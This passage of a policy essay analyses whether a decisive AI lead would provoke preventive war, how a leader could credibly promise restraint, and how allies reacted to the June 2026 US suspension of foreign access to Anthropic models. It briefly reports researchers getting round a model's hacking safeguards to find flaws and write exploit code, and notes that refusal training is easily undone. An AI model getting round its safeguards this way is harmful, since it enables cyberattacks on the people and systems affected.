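Nobody had a chance to prevent the jump in the American lead in 1991, but rivals have more warning of an AI lead. In the balancing inequality (p × B > C), a rival that watches a leader pull ahead can expect its chance of success, p, to fall and the cost, C, to rise. The benefit, B, is already large, because the rival can imagine what the finished lead would allow. The rival therefore has most reason to resist early. Brooks and Wohlforth may be right that states stop resisting once a lead passes some threshold, but the leader has to get through this early period first.

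Governments have thought this way before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, and the Soviet Union and China both built their arsenals. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a more worrying precedent. Karl Mueller, in his chapter on preventive attack for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites it as a disastrous war launched out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders might plausibly feel the same desperation if they faced a decisive loss in AI.

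### A promise the leader could later break

An attack would hurt both sides, so both should prefer a deal. The leader could promise never to use its advantage to destroy the rival, and the rival could promise to leave the leader's laboratories alone. But the rival has to keep its promise now, while the leader has to keep its own later, when the leader may be strong enough to break its word safely. If the rival expects the leader to do so, it may attack even though both sides would have been better off with the deal.

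Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is a standard treatment. Patell and Guest cite Powell for the point that a shift in power can turn bargaining into war even when each side has complete information about the other. Better intelligence would therefore not be enough to prevent such a war, and compensation would not be enough either if the rival stands to lose more later than the leader can hand over today.

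The binding Ikenberry describes has to overcome a milder version of the same problem. In 1945 the United States expected to deal with the same allies for decades, so those allies could punish it for breaking its word. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer care how others treated it.

### When would a rival act?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting now is worth 20 to the rival, while waiting is worth 50 if the leader shows restraint and 0 if the leader exploits its lead. If the rival puts the chance of exploitation at q, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − q) on average. The rival acts only if this is less than 20, which means q must be above 60%.

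Patell and Guest derive the same rule in a formal model. The rival holds back as long as the chance of exploitation is no greater than c/V, where c is what the rival loses by fighting and V is what it loses if the leader exploits its advantage. Both losses are relative to the peaceful outcome, so here c is 30 and V is 50.

Doubt about the technology matters as much as doubt about the leader's intentions. If the rival thinks the lead has only a 50% chance of being decisive, and expects to do as well under an indecisive lead as under a restrained leader, its chance of being exploited is at most 50%. The rival then never acts, even if it is certain the leader has the worst intentions.

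| Change to the example | The rival acts if it puts exploitation above |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Acting is worth only 10, because it would probably fail or bring retaliation | 80% |
| Waiting under a restrained leader is worth 80, because the leader shares its gains | 75% |
| Exploitation is worth −50, because it would end the rival's existence as a state | 30% |
| Exploitation is worth 25, because the rival could protect itself | It never acts |

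The fourth row is a reason not to take much comfort from the 60% figure. A government that fears for its survival may act on a fairly small chance of exploitation. We could then no longer assume that an even chance of a decisive lead would keep the peace, because the rival would act if it thought a decisive leader was more than 60% likely to exploit its lead.

### How likely is preventive action?

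Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on the expectation that any great power that sees a rival approaching a strategic monopoly will disable the rival's project, by sabotage if possible and by open attack if necessary. Because each side can foresee this, they argue, neither will try for a monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither superpower could attack and expect to survive retaliation. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers and doesn't depend on long treaty negotiations. Governments would still have to maintain it, as the superpowers preserved their mutual vulnerability by limiting missile defences in a 1972 treaty.

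Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two other researchers at RAND, an American public policy research organisation, are more doubtful in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). Patell and Guest put the RAND researchers' estimate of the danger at the low end of the range and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

Mueller's chapter gives several reasons to doubt that an AI race would lead to war. It would do so only if it gave a government a motive to attack and deterrence then failed, and deterrence works best against major wars between great powers, because the harm they would do is so plain. American AI is large and varied enough to be hard to cripple with a few small attacks, while a large attack could start a war with a nuclear power. China may not want to attack, since it could let American companies do the pioneering work, learn what it can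 through espionage, and hope to put the technology to better use. Mueller worries more about limited or hidden attacks, since a state that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Such attacks could also escalate.

The newest paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026), falls between these positions. It points out that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that a rival might be unable to eliminate an AI programme, and that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either power going to war over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and either power might take that risk rather than accept the other's permanent superiority. The danger would be greatest if one side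 could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Disbelief is the least dependable of these protections. Rendall and colleagues themselves think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of such a feedback loop. An AI race could also indirectly make war more likely. China claims Taiwan, a major source of AI chips, so competition over AI raises the stakes of an already dangerous dispute.

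War is only one of the three risks in their title. A country that races might also lose, or it might win and then lose control of what it has built, because competition rewards whoever spends least time on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued by contrast that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes that China would not attack first, that either China would then accept American terms or the United States could overthrow its government with tolerable losses, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They also doubt, at least judging by China's public behaviour, that it is racing towards superintelligence. If it is not, American talk of a race could prompt it to start.

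### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by accepting two assumptions of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, rivals have an excellent reason to attack the project. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they keep up and the lead disappears, but if they can't, they have more reason to use force.

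According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win the race. Rivals who didn't understand the stakes would not be racing, so the state would have no reason to hurry. Hiding the project is unlikely to work, because a large programme's energy use, supply chains and staff reveal it. If both sides might win, the race is too close for either to have time for safety.

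Even an American win could undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. The few people who controlled the AI system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If the leaders regard both outcomes as equally disastrous, they build it, but they would hold back if inspections cut the 20% to 5%.

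This is a strong reply to anyone who believes in a decisive advantage. It applies less to a government that wants an ordinary, broad lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman accept a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the shared assumption of a decisive advantage and concludes that neither side has much reason to take extreme measures for fear that the other will get there first.

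If both governments were convinced of that, most of the danger of preventive war would disappear. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, true or not. He advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AI can do for its armed forces. Washington has limited control over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's hope for "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia reason for alarm.

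Direct evidence is scarce. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, but players don't have to live with the consequences of a war. The nuclear record is more reassuring, because great powers considered preventive attacks on each other and held back. But the slower side in the nuclear race could still build its own deterrent, which might not be possible against a rival with a decisive lead in AI. A large preventive attack seems unlikely as long as both sides doubt that such a lead is possible, but a sudden, visible jump by one of them could quickly change that.

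### Why restraint is hard to prove

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade rivals to wait rather than start a preventive war. A state shows restraint, in their sense, if it could destroy other countries' independence ("trample" them) but chooses not to. It need not slow its AI research or give up its lead. They argue that reassuring rivals would serve the United States' own interests, because a preventive war would do it extreme harm even if it won. They point out that American planners during the Cold War sometimes designed nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

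They identify two problems that make restraint hard to prove. The first is that an AI lead would shift the balance of power. Other states now constrain the United States, so its present conduct is a poor guide to how it would act without those constraints. Financial penalties would also deter it less, because a sum that would hurt today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

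Intentions can also change. Officials leave, their successors may want different things, and great power may change the people who hold it. Waltz had the same worry about any dominant state. In the illustration, if the rival sees a 40% chance that the present government would exploit its lead, it waits. But if it also sees a 40% chance that a restrained government will give way to an aggressive one before the lead arrives, the total chance of exploitation rises to 64% (40% plus 40% of the remaining 60%), and the rival acts. Such worries are realistic. The United States kept to the 1972 treaty on missile defences for three decades before President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

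### Signals that cost something

Promises are easy to make, so a promise is believable only if a costly signal backs it. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from earlier research on how states communicate.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Can it show restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Only if the penalty outweighs the gain from exploitation |
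| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | No, because an aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if the lost refund outweighs the gain |

Spending money on troops and bases can distinguish a state that will fight from one that is bluffing. Spending can't prove restraint in the same way, because an aggressive leading state has even more to gain from a few quiet years than a restrained one does. The aggressive state will spend whatever the restrained one spends, wait, and then attack.

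A leader can also tie its hands by making a promise it would be penalized for breaking, but this works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If dominating its rival is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, the penalty has to be at least 100. A penalty that large would give restrained and aggressive leaders the same reason to keep the promise, though it would not reveal which kind the leader was. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to reputation alone would be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

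The United States could offer a more concrete assurance by placing a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination, which makes it politically difficult, and a leader with overwhelming power might take it back by force. A host ready to destroy the chips immediately would make this harder, because the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment.

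### Guarantees that remove the option

A leading state might instead make exploitation impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. American AI systems could lack the abilities that would most threaten other countries, or they could have those abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, whoever gave the order.

Hardware is one way to enforce such limits. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into AI hardware that would make its use follow agreed rules. Onni Aarne and James Petrie, two of the idea's main developers, have also suggested using them to preserve a balance between countries when one would otherwise pull far ahead. The technology might need several more years of development. A rival would also have to trust the chips, which could be difficult if its opponent had designed them.

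The obstacles to a full guarantee are severe:

- Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse.
- A rival would have to check the systems it knows about and also satisfy itself that no secret ones exist. The second task could require close monitoring of computing power across the whole United States.
- An AI system that is good at ordinary science may help to invent a weapon that works without AI, so a guarantee would have to cover a great deal of useful research.
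- One generation of AI helps to build the next, so each would have to pass the guarantee on. Making its goals that hard to change would also make mistakes harder to correct.

Patell and Guest discuss two even more speculative devices. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal, and either side might try to fool their sensors. Automatic penalties would disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. The precedent for these is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But those sanctions applied only to Iran, so the United States faced no automatic penalty when it abandoned the agreement in 2018. A rival would want penalties that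 applied to the United States, which, as the stronger party, would be better able to refuse them.

### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest also propose measures that need no technical breakthrough. They think each would be inadequate alone but that several together might work.

AI companies publish model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave. These could include a rule that models respect other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already accepted in the UN Charter. Even if officials could get around the rule, its presence would be some evidence of American intentions. Government rules could also make it harder to remove, for example by requiring agencies to audit any removal, limit access to models without it, and make changes through a public process.

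Other proposals concern appointments and oversight. A president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, above all to oversee the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes. Congress could end the waivers that let the defence secretary tell only a handful of its members about AI-derived weapons. It could also demand consultation before any first strike and close the gaps that allow presidents to delay reporting covert action. These rules would need careful wording, because one earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. New rules for such weapons could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

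Diplomacy would support the other efforts to reassure rivals. Private assurances are easy to give, so they are weak evidence of intentions, but regular talks provide some evidence of what American officials want. Talks can also draw attention to gains that both countries would share, such as progress against disease, and help American officials find out whether rivals believe them. Because intentions can change, assurances need renewing, which requires continuing contact.

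Patell and Guest think that whether promises of restraint could reassure a rival depends on what the rival believes. If it is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, restraint is very hard to make credible, although a great deal of policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might do it. They think it more realistic that the rival would be uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to trample others. If it thinks each of these is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of exploitation is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which is below the 60% line in the illustration. Modest reassurance could then be enough to keep it below that line. The promise might also have to hold only until the rival caught up or gained some other advantage.

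This conclusion is sensible, but it means that restraint is easier to believe when the danger is moderate than when it is greatest. Political conditions have also worsened. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments believe actions over words when the two conflict. The United States has recently seized Venezuela's president and attacked Iran. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so China may see little similarity to its own case. Still, an American pledge to respect sovereignty would now need more backing to be credible than it would have a year earlier.

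### Mutual restraint and riding out the danger

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 RAND essay, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. In Patell and Guest's plan, by contrast, the leader promises not to abuse its lead.

Mazarr developed the idea as an alternative to MAIM, the threats proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, which he considers dangerous and hard to believe. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of sites involved without nuclear war. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify an attack, and nobody could say when one was due. Each government would grow more suspicious of the other and could attack because of a misreading. He also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because the Cold War balance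 held only as long as neither side could gain by striking first, and MAIM would make striking first the rule.

His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds three things to the promises. Both governments would need good intelligence on AI progress, so that rumours did not cause panic. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to cripple by dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing essential services to keep running during disruption.

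Mazarr can rely on modest promises because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. AI might transform programming years before it transforms biology or manufacturing, so neither side would gain complete control all at once. If he is right, the rival in the illustration should put the chance that the lead is decisive well below 50%. If AI sharply speeds up its own research, rivals would have the same reasons to doubt his promises as Patell and Guest's, and reassuring them would depend mostly on the resilience.

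The "Rideout" strategy relies even less on trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI and keep as many options open as possible, whichever country gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it.

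Resilience has an advantage over promises because a rival can take it into account without trusting American intentions. Attacking the United States is worth less if the country is hard to cripple, perhaps 10 instead of 20, and China has less to fear from being second if it is hard to cripple too. In the illustration, a rival that would still have 25 after being exploited never attacks, however much it distrusts the leader. A leader that wants to avoid attack therefore has an interest in its rival's ability to survive, and it makes itself less safe if it tries to neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent.

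The two kinds of strategy can conflict, however. Chips deposited abroad reassure a rival because others can punish the leader by destroying them, while hardened data centres remove such means of punishment. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. A workable compromise may be to protect both countries' power grids and nuclear command systems while leaving the leader with something to lose if it breaks its word.

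### Less fear, or legitimacy?

Suppose a rival holds off attacking because it puts the chance of being exploited at 40%, but would attack if that chance rose to 70%. In Hurd's terms, its restraint comes from self-interest rather than legitimacy.

The restraint Patell and Guest describe would assure rivals of their survival and little else. The United States and the Soviet Union knew for decades that neither could safely destroy the other, yet neither accepted the other's right to lead. Such reassurance helps keep an order peaceful, but it does much less to make American leadership last, because that depends on whether others follow.

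Mueller describes something closer to legitimacy, in which China's leaders would view American leadership in AI with "warm enthusiasm". He writes that this would solve the problem of preventive attack, at least from China, but he calls it an ambitious hope for the present and thinks reassurance may work better with other countries. To get anywhere near such enthusiasm, the United States would probably have to offer a share of the benefits and some influence over how it used its AI. This is consistent with Finnemore's account of legitimation.

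Most of Patell and Guest's practical measures keep that influence within the United States. American companies would write the specifications, the Pentagon would run the safeguards, and Congress would oversee the weapons. Placing chips in a foreign country's custody and allowing a rival to carry out inspections would give outsiders real leverage over the United States, but Washington is least likely to accept those measures. Even if the easier measures reassured China enough to leave American data centres alone, it might still build its own AI, reject American rules and offer other countries an alternative.

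## Would allies accept dependence on American AI?

American allies have little reason to fear an attack over AI, but a country that relies on American models can lose access to them overnight, as every foreign user of two leading models did in June 2026.

### The June restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they could repair their own code before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The countries included Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

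A week later Anthropic released two newer models. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

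The order did not cover Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had extended to foreign partners ten days earlier, and some partners kept it. But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access to Mythos after the order, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU agency with access.

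Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, which gave no details of the danger. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first is a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

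Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But even if the government was right about the danger, its order made no distinction between a Canadian hospital and a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence rule that covers every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The Commerce Department had also advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely does not count as an export.

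An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Ikenberry argues that being able to challenge American decisions is one of the things that reassure allies about American power. That ability did not help allies much in this case, because the order took effect at once and a lawsuit takes months.

Washington relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 (letter quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The same day OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this limit, and argued that such a process should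 not become the long-term default.

The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, and later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6. In the meantime, Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to test its future models and quick warnings about misuse. It made no similar promise to foreign governments. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

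### What the allies wanted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that it is never a good idea to have only one option, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that his side would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. According to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Britain had no say over who could use the model.

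The criticism came from across the political spectrum. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists among the critics the French centrist Gabriel Attal, as well as Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who lead far-right parties in France and the Netherlands. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was dealing with security concerns that affected allies as well as the United States.

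Yet the same leaders wanted more American AI. At the G7 summit that week, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. Macron discussed with other leaders and technology executives how trusted partners might get the best ones, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

Wanting both more access and less reliance is consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI is worth 10 a year more to a country than the next best alternative, but that losing it suddenly would cost 40, because hospitals and ministries have reorganised their work around it. If d is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, relying on American AI is worthwhile when

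(1 − d) × 10 > d × 40

so d has to be below 20%. If the country keeps a back-up that reduces the damage from 40 to 10, it can accept any risk below 50%. A government with a fallback can therefore afford to use more American AI.

The back-up also weakens any American threat, since it reduces the harm Washington could do. The United States has to choose, to some extent, between allies that rely on its AI willingly and allies it can coerce. A larger lead would make that choice easier. If the ally's yearly gain rose from 10 to 30, it would tolerate a 43% risk even without a back-up.

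### Pax Silica

On 25 June, while Europeans were still locked out of both models, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American AI partnership, as the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The partnership aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, dates its launch to December 2025, when the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration. By August 2026 the partnership had 25 signatories.

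A separate statement on AI has 35 signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to favour growth over strict AI regulation.

Signing the main declaration commits a country to very little. The *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens with a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. In the closing passages, as published by the Government of Lithuania, signatories "intend" to cooperate more closely and to act against unfair trade practices "as appropriate", and they recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology. These passages do not oblige the United States to supply AI models or chips.

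Ten members went a little further in November, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The declaration provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times asks how the governments will finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

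People disagree about what kind of dependence the partnership creates. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads it, said signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency" (Central Chronicle, *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*). A Carnegie Endowment analysis of India's membership (2026) notes that others see a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints, the points in a supply chain where a few firms or countries can cut off supply.

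Both descriptions can be accurate. The members together may come to need China less, and the United States needs some of them for chips, memory, minerals and money. But most members individually need American chips and models far more than the United States needs anything they sell.

In Ikenberry's theory, a binding institution gives weaker members a voice, is hard to leave, and limits the leader. Of these features, Pax Silica has at most the beginnings of a voice for weaker members. Partners can discuss supply chains and security in its working groups, but they have no vote on access to models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios in July that partners should help set the controls so that nothing was imposed on them.

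Members would lose little by leaving Pax Silica now, because signing requires so little of them, although shared mines and factories could change that over a decade. Membership also seems to do little to limit the leader, since Britain, Japan and South Korea lost Fable 5 along with everyone else six months after becoming founding members. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that partner countries need clear incentives to take part. Guaranteed access to the best models would be an obvious one.

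### Four possible worlds

The value of a guarantee depends on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sorted the possibilities by how fast AI progresses and how far the best models are ahead of cheap or open ones.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

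In Chokepoint World, American companies learn to stop others from copying their models, and their supply of chips keeps them ahead. The US government then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems at home, especially those with military uses. The best strategy for some middle powers is to control a part of the supply chain that the United States cannot easily do without.

Tiered Access also has a large gap, but slower progress gives governments more time to negotiate a place in the upper tiers and meet the security standards Washington would demand.

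If the gap is small, almost every country can get a model close to the best, and access stops being the main problem. Countries then gain by using AI well. If progress is slower, those that adopt it early get an advantage. If progress is fast, countries have to reorganise their economies and public services quickly or fall far behind, and they must do this themselves, whatever the United States guarantees them.

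Nobody knows which world is coming, so Winter-Levy recommends measures that would help in several. Supply-chain leverage is useful in almost all of them and most useful in the most dangerous ones. It is also slow to build, as Taiwan's strength in chips goes back to investments in the early 1980s. A government that waits until the future is clear may start too late.

### Integrate or build at home?

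Anton Leicht, also of the Carnegie Endowment, has made one of the fuller cases for working with the American laboratories. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting the best AI to their governments and economies, while leaving others to compete to build it. This strategy makes the most of what these countries already have, such as hospitals, factories and skilled workers, and spares them the cost of a race they would probably lose.

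Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, takes the other side. She helped found EuroStack, a campaign for European-owned digital infrastructure, and wants European governments to buy from European suppliers. She argues that local firms cannot grow without customers. Integration therefore makes the dependence worse every year, because as long as ministries buy American services by default, the firms that might replace those services will stay small.

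They disagree partly about how heavy use affects a country's bargaining position. The research organisation Forethought suggests that the more a country uses American AI, the more an AI company loses by cutting it off. That is true of the companies, but the government gave the order in June, and the prospect of lost sales did not stop it. Heavy use also raises the damage from a cut-off, which is the 40 in the illustration. Heavy use probably gives a country more influence over how long a restriction lasts than over whether it happens.

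Hardware limits Caffarra's approach, because European data centres would still run mostly on American chips for years. Clemens Fuest, who heads the German economic institute ifo, wrote in a June research note that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, against 75% for the United States, according to DW. Owning the data centres would still help, because Washington can refuse to sell new chips but cannot easily switch off chips that a European company already owns, or a model that the company has already downloaded.

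The two approaches therefore conflict mainly over money. A modest European system that keeps essential services running makes it safer to use American AI for everything else. Trying to match the best American models would cost Europe far more and would hurt industries that had to use a weaker European model in the meantime.

Leicht himself argues in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that trade alone will protect an integrated country only while AI remains mainly civilian. If countries come to need nearly the best models to defend themselves, those without some strategic leverage will be at the mercy of their supplier. Chatham House similarly argues that siding with one AI superpower can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats or little technical capacity, but that the junior partner has little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change.

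Leicht has also sketched a more ambitious plan in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. Several middle powers would pay for a company organised like a leading AI laboratory, hire top engineers, give them enormous computing power and leave them alone. They would treat the cost like that of a warplane, without expecting a financial return. Leicht expects the United States would try to stop them with tariffs, a halt to intelligence sharing or a ban on chip sales, so the middle powers would have to threaten to withhold their own supplies, such as the Dutch machines that print chips.

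The threat might work, because the United States could not replace those machines quickly. But one government would have to risk its own industry and its American protection for the whole group, and each would prefer that another took the risk. Wohlforth expected this coordination problem to stop states from balancing against the United States. Leicht himself says, in the same interview with Reed, that the project probably will not happen.

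### What states have done

Governments have combined these strategies, and several of the clearest examples are older than the June order.

| Response | Example | Before or after the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | The EU signs the Pax Silica declaration | After |
| Hedging among American suppliers | The EU uses OpenAI's cybersecurity model while seeking Mythos | After |
| Infrastructure at home | The EU's "tech sovereignty" plan for data centres and chips | Before |
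| Sovereign models | South Korea picks five teams to build a national model | Before (August 2025) |
| Chinese open models | Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen | Before (November 2025) |
| Pooling | Leicht's proposed joint company | Proposal only |
| Chokepoint leverage | Leicht's proposed threat over chip-making machines | Proposal only |

The EU launched its sovereignty plan in early June, before the order. At the time, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the plan, spoke of avoiding risky dependence on any single company or country. The June episode increased support for such plans but cannot have caused them. Building data centres would also make economic sense for a region with so few, whoever governed in Washington.

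Singapore's choice shows why it is hard to sort countries into American and Chinese camps. It is a founding member of Pax Silica, yet its national programme released a language model for South-East Asia built on a Chinese model, after using American models for some earlier versions. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models are an attractive back-up for some uses, especially open models, which carry relatively little risk. Neither Washington nor Beijing can take back an open model that a country has downloaded, although later and better versions might not be available.

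A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, described governments' attitude to Axios, saying they would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere benefits if governments think this way, because it sells AI to those that want an alternative, but the table is consistent with his description.

### Is any of this balancing?

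Most of these responses fail Brooks and Wohlforth's first test of real balancing, which is whether a policy would limit American power in practice. A South Korean model or a European data centre reduces its owner's dependence on the United States without weakening the United States. Joining Pax Silica helps the American side against China. Only a credible threat to withhold chip-making machines would clearly limit American power, and that remains a proposal.

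The responses also involve little soft balancing, the use of diplomacy and economic measures to frustrate a stronger state. Allied leaders complained in June because they could not get enough American AI, and a government trying to check the American lead would be unlikely to ask to buy more of it.

Layne's idea of leash-slipping, in which states build up strength to gain freedom of action, fits better. Europe's plans are partly leash-slipping, and they could matter later. If Europe had its own data centres and adequate models, it would find it easier to refuse American demands on trade or regulation, whatever its reasons for building them.

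Self-interest explains most of the behaviour. Any customer who finds that a supplier can stop deliveries without notice will look for another, even if the customer considers the supplier's authority legitimate. In the illustration, a country that raises its estimate of d from 5% to 30% starts to want a back-up, whatever it thinks of American leadership.

The complaints are better evidence that something besides profit was at stake. The European Commission objected that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), a South Korean news report, ran under a headline about whether Washington now saw its allies as enemies. These objections concern how the United States treated its friends, and a short interruption of supply would not by itself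 provoke them. In Finnemore's terms, Washington had called these countries trusted partners and then applied a rule that did not distinguish them from other countries.

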